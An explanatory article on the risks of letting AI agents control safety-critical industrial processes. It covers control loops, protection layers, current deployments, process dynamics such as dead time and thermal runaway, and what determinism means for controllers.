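# Risks of AI agents that plan and act in safety-critical industrial control systems

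## How is an industrial process controlled, and where would an AI agent fit in?

An industrial control system is the set of instruments, computers and powered equipment that holds a physical process at the conditions its designers chose. Refineries, power stations, waterworks and chemical plants all depend on such systems. For decades engineers have built them from fixed-logic controllers, which respond to every input according to a program or formula written and tested before the plant started up. Since about 2023 researchers have been trying AI agents in the same role. These are programs that pursue a goal by choosing their own series of steps and carrying them out through other software. Automation companies now sell products they call AI agents. A poor choice that would mostly waste time in an office could rupture a vessel in a chemical plant. How large that risk is and what might contain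 it depend a good deal on how the plant works without an agent.

The computers, networks and devices that monitor or move physical equipment are called operational technology (OT). IBM's *What is operational technology (OT)?* distinguishes OT, which has to keep machinery running safely and reliably, from information technology (IT), which handles data.

### One vessel, one loop

Take a steel vessel in which two liquids react and give off heat. A hollow jacket surrounds it. Steam in the jacket warms the vessel at the start of a run, and cold water carries heat away once the reaction is going. The product comes out right at 80 °C. Well below that the reaction stalls, and well above it the reaction speeds up and gives off heat faster still. (The figures for this vessel are invented, but of a realistic size.)

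If a plant uses cooling water to keep a vessel at 80 °C, that target temperature is the setpoint. A thermometer in the vessel is a sensor. The motor-driven valve on the cooling-water line is an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical movement. A controller measures the temperature, compares it with the setpoint, computes a correction, moves the valve, and repeats. This cycle is a control loop, and a large plant can have thousands of them.

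Most loops compute the correction with a formula known as PID, after its proportional, integral and derivative terms. Write *e* for the error, here the number of degrees by which the vessel is too hot. The opening of the cooling valve is then:

opening = base + K₁ × *e* + K₂ × (sum of *e* over time) + K₃ × (rate of change of *e*)

Suppose the valve normally sits 30% open, and the temperature has climbed steadily from 80 °C to 84 °C over four minutes. The proportional term responds to the present error of 4 degrees, adding 5 percentage points per degree, or 20 points. The integral term responds to the accumulated error of 8 degree-minutes (an average of 2 degrees for 4 minutes), adding half a point per degree-minute, or 4 points. Engineers include the integral term because the proportional term opens the valve further only while some error remains, so on its own it would usually leave the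 vessel permanently slightly too hot. The derivative term responds to the rate of change, 1 degree per minute, adding 4 points for each degree per minute, or another 4 points. Together, the three terms move the valve to 58% open.

An engineer picks the three constants when setting up the loop. After that, anyone with the temperature record can calculate what the valve will do.

In many factories the formula runs on a programmable logic controller (PLC), an industrial computer that repeats one cycle. It copies the state of every input into memory, runs its program from top to bottom and writes the results to its outputs. Each cycle usually takes a few milliseconds to a few tens of milliseconds. The program also contains simple rules, such as closing the feed valve if the stirrer stops. Engineers call a PLC deterministic because the same inputs and internal state give the same output within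 a known maximum time.

People watch the plant through a supervisory system and rarely deal with the PLC directly. The system gathers readings from many controllers, plots them as trends, sounds alarms and passes commands back down. Operations spread over a wide area, such as pipelines, tend to use SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). Big chemical sites more often have a distributed control system (DCS), which combines the operators' screens with the controllers that run the loops. An operator who wants the vessel at 82 °C types the new setpoint into the supervisory system, and the controller uses the PID formula to bring the vessel to that temperature.

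### What stands between a bad move and an accident

If the cooling-water valve sticks half shut, the basic control layer responds first, using the PID formula to call for more cooling. That would correct an ordinary disturbance, but with the valve stuck, the temperature keeps rising.

At 88 °C an alarm sounds, and the operator becomes the next layer, who might cut the feed or open a bypass around the stuck valve. At 95 °C an interlock, a fixed rule that blocks or forces an action when a stated condition holds, closes the feed valves regardless of the operator's commands or the PID formula's output. Many plants run interlocks on the same controllers as the basic loops, which is cheap and convenient but means that one broken controller can disable both.

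The safety instrumented system has its own thermometers, logic and shut-off valves, and its only task is to bring the process to a safe state. At 105 °C it shuts off the feed and opens an emergency cooling line. Functional-safety standards, which cover the part of safety that depends on control and protection equipment working correctly, grade each function of such a system on a scale of four safety integrity levels. If the system fails, rising pressure opens a spring-loaded relief valve, which contains no software, and the contents vent to a catch tank.

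Engineers call this arrangement layers of protection. It works to the extent that the layers are independent, so that whatever disables one layer does not also disable the next. Much of the risk from an AI agent therefore depends on which layers its commands can reach.

The Purdue model is a second map of the plant, showing where the computers sit. It sorts equipment into levels by distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) lists typical uses of AI at each level. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published it with partner agencies from the United States and six other countries.

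| Purdue level | What sits there | In the reactor plant | AI uses that CISA lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sensors and actuators | Thermometer, cooling valve | Source of training data |
| 1 | PLCs and other local controllers | PID loop, interlocks | Small pre-trained models, e.g. for spotting anomalies |
| 2 | SCADA, DCS, operators' screens | Trends, alarms, setpoint entry | Early signs of equipment faults |
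| 3 | Site-wide systems, data archives | Batch records, production schedule | Maintenance forecasts, advice to operators |
| 4–5 | Business networks | Orders, purchasing | Language models and agents for office workflows |

In this scheme, predictive models, which are trained on numbers, typically work at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which are trained on text and produce text, belong at levels 4 and 5, possibly working on data copied out of the plant. If an agent built on a language model adjusted the reactor, it would depart from the usual arrangement by sending commands from the top levels to the bottom ones.

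### What an AI agent is

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. A developer turns it into an agent by wrapping it in a program that supplies a goal, the current readings and a list of tools. A tool is any software that the model can call through this program, such as a search of the plant's data archive, a simulation or a command to a PLC. The model writes a plan based on the goal and readings, then requests a tool. The program runs the tool and returns the result, which the model uses to plan again.

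In the reactor plant, suppose the agent's goal is to hold product quality, and the vessel is running hot even though the controller has commanded the cooling valve to open fully. The agent checks the trend in cooling-water flow and finds that the flow is low. It searches the maintenance log and finds a note from two years ago about a blocked strainer on the same line. It drafts a plan to cut the feed by a fifth, switch to the spare pump and check the flow after two minutes, then sends the first command. Nobody programmed that sequence, and the model might produce a different one if the log were worded differently.

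*Autonomous Control Leveraging LLMs* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2025) describes a more guarded version, designed at Imperial College London. When a monitoring agent detects a sensor reading outside its allowed band, an action agent proposes a move, such as a change of operating state or a new setpoint. The move runs first on a digital twin, a simulation kept in step with the real plant, and a validation agent checks the simulated outcome against rules. If the outcome breaks a limit, a reprompting agent turns the rejection into a new instruction and the action agent tries again. After a set number of failures, the system hands over to a conservative fallback policy or a human operator. How good this check is depends on the twin and the rules.

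CISA uses the word "agent" more broadly, for any software that uses AI models to process data, make decisions and start actions on its own, whether or not it includes a language model. This definition covers agents trained by reinforcement learning, a method in which a program learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator, which action earns the highest score in each situation. These agents do not read maintenance logs or write out plans. Several industrial systems sold as "AI agents" are of this kind, so it helps to check which kind a product is.

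An AI agent works out its response when a situation arises, whereas a PLC program follows rules that an engineer wrote beforehand to cover each combination of inputs. In a situation that nobody foresaw, the program's response is whatever those rules happen to produce.

Model-predictive control makes a more interesting comparison, because it plans too. Refineries have used it since the 1980s. The controller holds a mathematical model of the vessel, which predicts how the temperature will answer to movements of the valve. Every minute or so it searches for the series of future valve positions that makes this sum as small as possible:

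Σ (predicted temperature − 80)² + λ × Σ (change in valve position)²

subject to stated constraints, for instance that the valve stays between 0 and 100% and the predicted temperature never passes 90 °C. The weight λ sets how much the controller should avoid jerking the valve about. It then carries out only the first move of the series, takes a new measurement and solves the whole problem again.

A conventional controller can look ahead, compare alternatives and revise its plan every minute, but only within the problem its engineers defined. It will never switch to the spare pump, because no variable in that problem represents a pump. It can fail if its model no longer matches the vessel or if no series of moves satisfies all the constraints, but engineers can list those failures in advance and decide what should happen in each. A language-model agent has an open-ended set of possible plans,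 and the only firm limits on it are the tools it has and any checks on what those tools do.

### Four positions an agent can hold

What an agent can damage depends less on how clever it is than on what its output connects to. There are roughly four possibilities.

An agent that advises an operator changes nothing in the plant by itself, but it can influence what the operator looks at and thinks is happening. Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant is a product of this type. According to Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026), it uses language models to analyse plant data and warn operators of trouble, and in pilots with Chevron and TotalEnergies it did so on average 5 to 10 minutes before an alarm would have sounded. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* describes the trial at the Port Arthur refinery in Texas, where the assistant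 correctly forecast five events on a unit that cracks heavy oil residue, with an average warning of 12 minutes. The article does not give the number of false warnings, so it is hard to judge how useful the warnings are.

An agent that writes setpoints can change a reactor's target temperature from 80 °C to 86 °C. The PID controller still moves the valve, and the alarms, interlocks and safety system keep their own limits. Model-predictive controllers commonly adjust setpoints already, so plants have experience with software in this role. The hazards are that the agent sets a target the equipment cannot safely sustain, or changes targets faster than the process can settle.

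When the agent commands actuators directly, it replaces the PID formula and decides how far the cooling valve opens, minute by minute or second by second. Its timing matters as much as its judgement, and a bad output can affect the vessel without passing through a basic control loop. The interlocks and the safety system remain, provided nobody has given the agent access to them.

Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, has gone furthest in this direction, using reinforcement learning without a language model. Yokogawa (2025) announced that several of its agents "directly and autonomously control" acid gas removal at Aramco's Fadhili Gas Plant in Saudi Arabia. This process uses a chemical called an amine to remove corrosive gases from raw natural gas. The company trained and tested the agents on a simulator of the plant, then introduced them to the real unit in three phases. Engineer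 Live's *Autonomous control has reached a new milestone at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant* adds that the agents work through the existing distributed control system and that the plant's safety and interlock functions stayed fully intact. The article does not specify whether the agents move the valves themselves or set targets for loops that do, so they may only be writing setpoints.

In the remaining position, the agent writes control code. It changes the controller itself, including the constants in the PID formula, the rules in the PLC program, and potentially the interlocks if they run on the same machine. Siemens' *The new AI agent doesn't just make suggestions* (2026) describes the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes PLC code, builds operators' screens and configures devices inside TIA Portal, the software engineers use to program Siemens controllers. Siemens says that more than 100 companies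 in 19 countries use the agent, and that it refines its work until it meets set quality benchmarks. Blockport's *Siemens launches Eigen AI for automated PLC and HMI engineering* reports that the results then go to a human for review and approval.

Code-writing can be either the mildest of the active roles or the most far-reaching, depending on when the code reaches the plant. If an agent drafts a program that engineers test and load at the next shutdown, the plant still runs on an ordinary fixed-logic controller, and engineers can inspect the program for mistakes as they would one written by a person. If an agent rewrites the program while the plant is running, each edit may invalidate any of the assumptions behind the earlier tests. *Agentic AI in OT* (Krans and Idzikowski, 2026) places this at the end of a long progression that begins with agents that monitor and notify, continues with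 agents whose recommendations people try out on a digital twin, and only later reaches agents that update control logic in real time with no human involved.

### How far this has gone

The best-known figures come from a 2026 survey by the SANS Institute, an American organisation that trains security specialists. Its announcement of the results, *AI Threats to OT and ICS Security* (2026), lists among its topics the risk from cloud-connected AI with write access to industrial control systems (ICS). Help Net Security's *AI has ended the assumption that an obscure OT device is a safe one* (2026) reports that 37% of the organisations surveyed have deployed or are piloting AI for automation, production optimisation or process control. Among operational deployments, 26% can write data or commands back to control systems, most of them over a cloud connection. Another 26% of respondents were unsure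 whether theirs could.

Help Net Security doesn't give the survey's sample size or its definition of AI. The category as worded is much wider than agents, and would presumably include a trained model that trims a furnace's fuel use. It is also unclear what group the 26% is a share of. If it is the 37% who have or are trying such systems, just under one organisation in ten has AI that can write to its controllers.

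The "unsure" answers are arguably more troubling. A typical installation involves an AI platform, a cloud host and the vendor of the automation equipment that the AI connects to. SANS author Michael Hoffman found that no single party documents whether the combined system can send commands. A company in that situation can't tell which of the four positions its AI occupies.

Adoption appears to be lower for AI agents specifically. Nozomi Networks' *Less than 8% of OT and ICS Companies Have Robust AI Deployment* (2026) announces a survey sponsored by Nozomi, which sells industrial security products, and another vendor. In the survey, 5.0% of respondents had agentic AI in production and 16.2% had it in pilots. These agents do cybersecurity work, such as sorting alerts, and play no part in running the process. Only 11.9% of respondents had formally mapped which AI-driven decisions could affect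 physical processes, safety systems or continued operation.

This fits what Krans and Idzikowski report from their work at ACS, a firm that builds control systems for industrial clients. They write that most deployments are at the earliest stage, where an agent flags a pattern and a person decides what to do. They also describe engineers and operators trying out AI tools on their own, often without company rules on how those tools may be used with critical systems. Product announcements from late 2026 also describe tools that assist engineers. The agents that Emerson (2026) added to its AspenTech software help with process simulations and refinery planning. Honeywell's platform for the Dangote refinery in Nigeria will help engineers weigh possible operating adjustments, according to Chemical Processing's *Honeywell Launches AI Platform at Dangote Refinery*. Judging by the published record,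 language-model agents that send their own commands to equipment are still found mostly in laboratories rather than working plants.

### Why companies want agents at all

One reason to use AI agents is to save money. Engineer Live reports preliminary savings at Fadhili of 10 to 15% in amine and steam and about 5% in electricity, with far fewer manual interventions by operators. Control Global's *Aramco and Yokogawa commission autonomous-control, AI agents* notes that the two companies are still evaluating the project, and the figures come from parties with an interest in the results.

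The other common reason is a shortage of staff. Vyas and Mercangöz cite an estimate that more than 2.1 million American manufacturing jobs could be unfilled by 2030. In Honeywell's launch statement, reprinted in NCNONLINE's *Honeywell Unveils Commercial Launch of AI-Powered Control Room Assistant Following Successful Pilot*, the head of its process automation business speaks of the knowledge that retiring workers will take with them. In a 2026 SANS survey of 696 practitioners, 68% said that losing one or two veteran employees would delay their response to an incident or create severe operational risk, according to Help Net Security's *CISOs say OT will survive a cyberattack* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *OT Incidents Hit a Third of Industrial Organizations, SANS Finds* (2026) reports that a third of organisations in the survey are deploying AI or automation to make up for staff shortages.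 The most common investment, however, was in detecting threats and anomalies, which is very different from controlling an industrial process.

Even a fully staffed control room can struggle with a serious fault. The fault may set off scores of alarms within minutes, which engineers call an alarm flood, and the operator has to find the cause among the consequences. The operator may also never have seen the fault before. Vyas and Mercangöz argue that people in this position fall back on memory and rules of thumb and depart from the official procedure. They argue that a language model would help because it can read free text as well as sensor data and can reason about a case no one wrote a rule for.

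The argument is fair about operators but weaker as a case for the agent, because a fault too rare for operators to have practised also leaves few records to train the agent on and few real cases to test it against. Krans and Idzikowski, who broadly favour agents, also point out that mathematical models that are reliable in the normal operating range can fail at physical extremes. They expect people to keep supervising agents in hazardous plants however well the agents perform in testing.

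## Which properties of a physical process make an unpredictable controller dangerous?

An AI agent that writes software can usually afford to be wrong. If its program fails a test, it can read the error message and try again, and if it damages a file, someone can restore yesterday's copy. The failed attempt costs time and leaves everything else as it was. (There are exceptions, such as a sent email or a deleted database that had no backup.)

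An agent controlling a physical process can rarely retry from the same starting state or pause the process while it plans. Every command to the reactor vessel in the previous section heats, cools, fills or empties something, so a second attempt starts from wherever the first one left the vessel. The reaction also continues while the agent works out its next step. The harm from a late, wrong or inconsistent command depends on the process as much as on the agent.

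### Dead time and inertia

Dead time is the delay before a process shows any response to an action. Suppose a vessel's thermometer sits in a pipe downstream, and liquid takes 40 seconds to reach it. An agent that opens the cooling valve sees no change for 40 seconds. It may conclude that the command failed and open the valve further, which would be a reasonable retry in software. By the time the thermometer registers the first correction, the agent has already added more cooling, and the vessel ends up too cold.

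A process with high inertia starts responding at once, but the response builds slowly. Several tonnes of hot liquid and steel, for example, take a long time to change temperature. This helps a slow controller, because a brief bad command has little effect. But after a bad command has run for ten minutes, recovery may take just as long.

Control engineers can calculate how much delay a loop can tolerate. If the vessel's temperature swings up and down in a regular wave, the controller responds with a wave of valve movements, and their cooling effect reaches the thermometer some time later. Extra cooling that arrives while the vessel is hot shrinks the swing, but if it arrives half a cycle late, the vessel is already too cold and the cooling makes the swing larger.

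Lag is measured in degrees, with 360 to a full cycle. At the crossover frequency ω, the correction comes back as large as the swing that caused it. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop can take at that frequency before the swing sustains itself. *Phase Margin*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Illinois, gives at least 45 degrees as a rule of thumb, and the textbook *Process Control*, on O'Reilly's online platform, recommends at least 60.

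A delay of τ seconds uses up part of that margin. The university course notes *Delay and delay margin* derive the amount:

lost phase = ω × τ (in radians; one radian is about 57 degrees)

In a loop with a crossover frequency of 0.02 radians per second, one full swing lasts a little over five minutes. A delay of 30 seconds reduces the phase margin by 0.02 × 30 = 0.6 radians, or about 34 degrees. The loop remains stable, but with only 11 to 26 degrees of margin left, its swings die away slowly. A delay of 90 seconds reduces the margin by 1.8 radians, or about 103 degrees, which is more than the whole margin. The loop then oscillates with growing swings until the valve is travelling between fully open and fully shut. The longest delay this loop can tolerate is its original margin in radians divided by the crossover frequency, which gives between 39 and 52 seconds. An agent that calls a large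 language model several times for each decision could plausibly exceed that.

The tolerable delay also depends on how strongly the controller responds. In a worked example in *Delay and delay margin*, making the response ten times as strong cuts the tolerable delay from about 3.5 seconds to 0.3. Engineers can therefore accommodate a slow agent by having it correct gently, provided the process does not need faster correction.

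This arithmetic assumes a constant delay. Digital control theory normally does too, and it also assumes evenly spaced measurements (Cervin, Henriksson and colleagues, 2003). Engineers can handle a constant delay with a Smith predictor, which runs a model of the process alongside the real one and corrects for what the thermometer will show once the dead time has passed. Steinberger and Horn (2020) write in *From classical to Networked Control* that this method is well established for constant delays but does not guarantee stability when delays vary, as they do when measurements cross a network. They provide separate stability tests that work if the delays stay within known bounds.

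In *The Jitter Margin and Its Application in the Design of Real-Time Control*, Cervin, Lincoln and colleagues (2004) analysed a fast loop whose PID controller ran every 10 milliseconds. The loop tolerated a constant delay of up to 7.8 milliseconds, but when the delay could vary freely from one cycle to the next, they could guarantee stability only up to 3.7 milliseconds. Their method is conservative, so the true limit for a varying delay may be somewhat higher.

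In *Robust Control Design for LTI Systems with Sampling-Time Jitter*, Schwarzmann and Lunze (2026) simulated a controller designed to act every tenth of a second. The control loop stayed stable when every interval was 15% too long and when every interval was 15% too short, but it diverged when long and short intervals alternated. The effect of two successive intervals is the product of two different responses, and this product can amplify a deviation even if either response, repeated on its own, would shrink it. Testing an agent only at its fastest and slowest would miss this kind of failure.

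Schwarzmann and Lunze also designed controllers that stayed stable under any pattern of intervals, though the one with the strongest guarantee was slower. Their method needs a firm upper limit on the variation. If an agent answers one request in 5 seconds and the next in 80, and nobody knows the maximum, engineers have no limit to design for.

### Deviations that grow on their own

A heated building left alone drifts towards the temperature outside and stops there. Some processes behave more like a broom balanced on a fingertip, where any lean makes the broom lean further. Engineers call such a process unstable. A small deviation *x*₀ grows as

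*x*(*t*) = *x*₀ × e^(*t*/*T*)

where *T* is the time the deviation takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7. Suppose a small, fast-reacting vessel has a *T* of 60 seconds and a hard limit 10 degrees above its setpoint. A deviation of 1 degree reaches the limit in 60 × ln 10, or about 138 seconds. If the controller takes 30 seconds to respond, it faces a deviation of 1.65 degrees. If it takes 90 seconds, it faces 4.5 degrees, and needs a correction nearly three times as large.

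A late correction may no longer work. Suppose a fully open cooling valve can just hold back a temperature deviation of 4 degrees, and the vessel passes that point after 83 seconds. If an agent responds perfectly at 90 seconds by opening the valve fully, it only delays the breach of the temperature limit from a little over two minutes to about four. The vessel is still 5.5 degrees below the limit when the agent acts, so a display of the distance to the limit would not show that ordinary cooling can no longer prevent the breach.

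In functional safety, the time available is called process safety time. *Process Safety Time*, from the users' association EEMUA, follows IEC 61508, the general international standard, in defining it as the time between a failure and the hazardous event if the safety function does not act. For the small vessel it is 138 seconds, counted from the moment a fault causes the 1-degree deviation. *The Importance of Time*, by the chip maker Analog Devices, quotes another part of the standard, under which the period ends when the protective action has to be complete. This wording is more useful to a designer because it includes the time a valve needs to close.

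A safety function cannot use the whole process safety time. The trade journal PTQ, in its *Revamps 2025 Issue* (2025), separates the time the process takes to reach the trip point, the reading at which the safety function starts, from the time left after that. With a trip point 6 degrees above the setpoint, the small vessel takes about 107 of its 138 seconds to get there, which leaves about 31 seconds for the sensor, the logic and the shut-off valve. Specialists disagree about how to apply the term. A member of the committee for the process-industry standard, speaking on Kenexis' *Functional Safety Podcast* (2025), called it confusing and its definition only partly helpful. Anyone quoting a process safety time for an agent to work within should say when that time starts and ends.

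Instability also removes an AI agent's usual fallback, which is to stop and ask a person. Stein (2003) stresses that an unstable plant needs a working controller at every moment. His example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft whose deviations in some conditions grew at a rate of 6 per second, doubling in about an eighth of a second. For such aircraft, he writes, "if the controller fails, you eject or you die." He suggests that the control equipment should remain accurate at frequencies at least ten times the growth rate. The rule comes from aircraft, but for the small vessel it would require a controller that is accurate over time scales of about 6 seconds. If an agent paused for a minute to wait for approval, the deviation would keep growing during that time.

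### Thermal runaway

A chemical reactor can become unstable when the reaction produces heat faster than the cooling jacket removes it. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, from the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), explains that heat removal increases linearly with temperature, while heat production increases exponentially, roughly doubling with every 10 °C rise.

Suppose the original reactor vessel produces 100 kW of heat at 80 °C, and a jacket held at 20 °C removes exactly 100 kW. If the cooling valve stays where it is, the balance at other temperatures looks like this:

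| Temperature | Heat produced | Heat removed | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 °C | 71 kW | 92 kW | −21 kW |
| 80 °C | 100 kW | 100 kW | 0 |
| 85 °C | 141 kW | 108 kW | 33 kW |
| 90 °C | 200 kW | 117 kW | 83 kW |
| 100 °C | 400 kW | 133 kW | 267 kW |

A vessel slightly too hot gets hotter, and one slightly too cold gets colder until the reaction stalls. Only the controller keeps it at 80 °C, by moving the valve. The vessel would settle by itself only if each extra degree increased heat removal more than heat production. Under the doubling rule, that requires a jacket no more than about 14 °C cooler than the liquid. Removing the same heat with that smaller temperature difference requires a larger cooling surface or better flow. A company could make that change before letting any agent control the valve.

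Runaway is also faster than exponential, because the growth rate rises with temperature. If small deviations in this vessel grew with a *T* of 60 seconds, a 1-degree deviation would reach 10 degrees in about 116 seconds under the full heat balance, compared with 138 under the exponential formula. An agent that extrapolated from the first minute would overestimate the time it had left.

On 19 December 2007, a runaway reaction destroyed T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, killing four people and injuring 32. No AI was involved. An operator ran the process from a control room through an ordinary computerised control system. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB) reconstructed the accident in *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009).

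The company was making its 175th batch of a petrol additive in a 2,450-gallon reactor. At about 11:00 the operator began heating the mixture to melt blocks of sodium metal. He probably started the mixer at about 99 °C and turned the heating off at about 149 °C, as the procedure required. By then the reaction's own heat was raising the temperature. He was due to start the cooling water at about 182 °C, but the temperature kept rising. At 1:23 pm he had a colleague phone the owners about a cooling problem, and at 1:33 pm the reactor burst.

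The explosion came at least ten minutes after cooling failed, though the record does not give the exact minute of the failure. Much of that time may have been too late to stop the reaction. When the CSB had the recipe tested in a sealed cell, a second reaction, between the sodium and the solvent, became dominant above about 199 °C, only 17 °C above the point where cooling should have begun. The temperature in the test then rose at about 1,300 °C per minute and the pressure at about 2,200 bar per minute.

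The reactor had a rupture disk, a metal plate that bursts to release pressure, which employees said was set at 400 pounds per square inch (about 28 bar). The CSB concluded that a relief device of any size at that setting would probably not have saved the reactor once the second reaction began. A disk set at 75 pounds per square inch (about 5 bar) would probably have vented the first reaction and prevented the second. The accident was therefore reversible up to a certain temperature but not a few degrees above it, and the company did not know what that temperature was.

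In one explosion, the energy came from ingredients loaded hours earlier, and the CSB estimated it was equivalent to 1,400 pounds of TNT. A controller needs little power of its own to release stored energy. One missed command is enough, and switching the controller off afterwards leaves the energy in the vessel. Shutting down the equipment can also be a mistake. HSE warns that a powder drier can stay hot long enough after shutdown for leftover powder to start decomposing.

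T2's history also shows the limits of learning from experience. The owner who developed the recipe ran about 110 test batches in a one-litre reactor and reported no extreme heating. The full-size reactor overheated unexpectedly in three of its first ten batches, once in an uncontrolled reaction, and the company adjusted the procedure and carried on. In 2005 it made the batches a third larger. An agent trained on the plant's later records would have seen well over a hundred batches that ended without an explosion, but very little data on what happens above 199 °C.

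*Runaway reactions. Part 2 Causes of Accidents in selected CSB case histories* describes a 1998 accident at a Morton International dye plant in New Jersey, where workers expected a run to take six to eight hours and the reaction ran away within half an hour. Accidents of this type still happen. The CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Releases Final Report on Fatal 2024 Explosion* (2026) attributes two deaths at a caramel-colouring plant in Kentucky to a runaway in a reactor about the same size as T2's.

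### Slow equipment and coupled units

A correct and prompt command can still take effect too late if the equipment moves slowly. Suppose the cooling valve takes 60 seconds to travel from shut to fully open and is now 30% open. An agent orders 80%, changes its plan after 20 seconds and orders 20%, then changes back 20 seconds later. In those 40 seconds the valve opens to about 63% and returns to 30%, without reaching either target. Each order might have worked if the agent had kept to it, and each would look sensible in the log, but together they gave the vessel a pattern of cooling that nobody chose.

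An unstable system can go out of control when its actuators reach their speed limit. Stein describes the crash of a prototype Saab Gripen fighter on landing in February 1989, which investigators attributed to growing oscillations with the control surfaces at the limits of their movement. In his simulations of the X-29, small commands produce an orderly response, but once the control surfaces are moving as fast as they can, a slightly larger command makes the aircraft diverge. A trial that used only modest commands would not reveal this danger. Fixed limits on the size and speed of an agent's commands are one precaution, but they must leave the actuators enough capacity to respond to disturbances as well.

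Units in a plant also affect one another through shared pipes, heat and power. In the previous section, an agent dealt with a blocked strainer by switching the reactor to a spare pump. If that pump also serves a second reactor, the agent has restored cooling to one reactor by taking it from another. In a tightly coupled plant, such effects spread quickly because there is little slack between units to absorb them.

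Stein interprets the Chernobyl accident of April 1986 as a failure of this kind, though he calls his interpretation very simplified. At low power, extra steam in that type of reactor strengthened the nuclear reaction, which made more steam. The operators were preparing an electrical test when an oversight let the power fall far too low. They recovered part of it by pulling out control rods, which restrain the reaction. High water flow then removed the steam and weakened the reaction, so they pulled out more rods. Six to eight rods remained in the core, although the rules required at least 30. The operators also switched off some of the automatic shutdown circuits.

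When the operators reduced the excess water, steam returned and the power controls could barely keep up. The test itself cut the steam flow to a turbine, and the steam in the core rose again. The controls drove in every available bank of rods at full speed, but this was too little and too slow. Stein estimates that the power grew at a rate of 1.5 to 2 per second, or doubled roughly every 0.4 seconds.

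According to Stein, no hardware failed. Several corrections addressed the reading the operators were watching but used up the reserve they would need later. An agent told to hold one reading steady could likewise use up reserves across a plant, and its performance on that reading would look good until they ran out.

### What the instruments do not show

A controller can respond only to what it measures or can infer from those measurements. At T2, the operator's screen showed temperature and pressure. The CSB listed several ways the cooling could have failed, including a stuck valve, a blocked pipe, mineral scale inside the jacket and a faulty temperature reading. Most of these would look much the same on a temperature trend, yet they call for different actions. For example, opening the supply valve further would not clear a blocked pipe. The company did no preventive maintenance on the cooling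 system, so even an agent able to read every log would probably have found little to distinguish the causes.

A bad command can also create a hazard that stays hidden until later. Suppose an agent overcools the original vessel to 65 °C while the feed keeps flowing. The reaction slows and unreacted liquid builds up, but the thermometer shows only a cooler vessel, which looks safer. When the agent later warms the vessel back to 80 °C, the accumulated liquid reacts together and may give off more heat than the jacket can remove. An ordinary PID loop can also overcool the vessel, but engineers can foresee how that would happen and add an interlock that stops the feed below a minimum temperature. An agent that invents its own sequences of commands has more ways to reach dangerous states that nobody thought to measure.

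### How processes compare

Processes differ enormously in the time they allow and in how much of the damage people can undo. The table orders six of them from slowest to fastest. The reactor and Chernobyl rows come from accident investigations and analysis. The other four are calculations from round figures of a realistic size, and show only the order of magnitude:

- The building loses heat with a time constant of 50 hours, and stands at 20 °C on a freezing day.
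- The storage tank has 1,000 cubic metres of free space and fills at 500 cubic metres an hour.
- The grid's spinning machines store as much energy as its customers use in 5 seconds, and it loses a tenth of its generation.
- The turbine's rotor stores 5 seconds' worth of full output, and the generator suddenly disconnects with the steam still on.

| Process | Time available | Can people undo the damage? |
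|---|---|---|
| Building heating | About 5 hours to cool by 2 °C | Yes, by turning the heating back on |
| Tank farm | About 2 hours until the tank overflows | Yes before the overflow, often not after it |
| Exothermic reactor | Minutes: at least 10 at T2 from cooling loss to explosion (CSB) | Only below the temperature at which runaway takes over |
| Power grid | About 2 seconds for frequency to fall from 50 to 49 Hz, if nothing responds | Mostly, though restoring supply after a blackout is slow |
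| Steam turbine | About 1 second to reach 10% overspeed | Yes if the steam valves shut in time, no once the rotor breaks |
| Chernobyl reactor at low power | Power doubled in about 0.4 seconds (Stein) | No |

An agent that needs a minute to respond could run a building's heating with little danger. It could manage a tank farm if something else reliably stopped the pumps when a tank's level got too high. It would be too slow to protect a turbine from overspeed, however good its judgement, though it might safely suggest the turbine's output for the next day. Speed alone is a poor guide to a process's risk. HSE notes that a reactive material in storage can warm itself gradually until it explodes.

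A plant's place in the table can also change with its operating conditions. The Chernobyl reactor was stable at its normal output but became unstable at low power, which it had to pass through at every start-up and shutdown. Trials of an agent at full power would have given the operators little idea of how the agent would behave at low power.

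## What does "deterministic" mean for a controller, and where does an AI agent fall short?

Control engineers often object that AI agents are not deterministic, and vendors reply that plants never were either. They are frequently talking about different things, because the word covers at least four properties:

- **Repeatability:** the same inputs and internal state always give the same output.
- **Bounded timing:** an answer arrives within a maximum time that someone has proved in advance.
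- **Inspectability:** engineers can work out what the controller will do in every case before they use it.
- **Controlled change:** the controller's behaviour stays the same until someone decides to change it and records the decision.

A controller can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a program that picks one of two valve positions at random every 10 milliseconds has bounded timing, and an engineer can read all of it in a minute, but its output is not repeatable.

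### How a PLC gets all four

A PLC works from a stored copy of its inputs, so a reading cannot change halfway through a cycle. Its internal state, which includes timers and counters, can make the output differ between two cycles with identical inputs, but an engineer can look up the timer and counter values.

Engineers estimate the worst-case execution time, which is the longest the program could take along any path through it. They can do this because every loop has a fixed maximum number of iterations. Suppose this time is 15 milliseconds. If the reactor's stirrer stops just after the PLC has read its inputs, the PLC misses the event in that cycle and responds at the end of the next one. The slowest response is therefore 2 × 15 = 30 milliseconds, plus the delays in the wiring and the valve. A separate timer called a watchdog guards against errors in the estimate. The program must reset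 it every cycle. If it doesn't do so within, say, 150 milliseconds, the PLC stops and its outputs go to positions engineers chose beforehand.

Engineers write the protective rules as a cause-and-effect table. For the reactor vessel it might look like this, with the last row belonging to the safety instrumented system:

| Cause | Sound alarm | Close feed valves | Open emergency cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
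| Vessel above 88 °C | X | | |
| Stirrer stopped | X | X | |
| Vessel above 95 °C | X | X | |
| Vessel above 105 °C | X | X | X |

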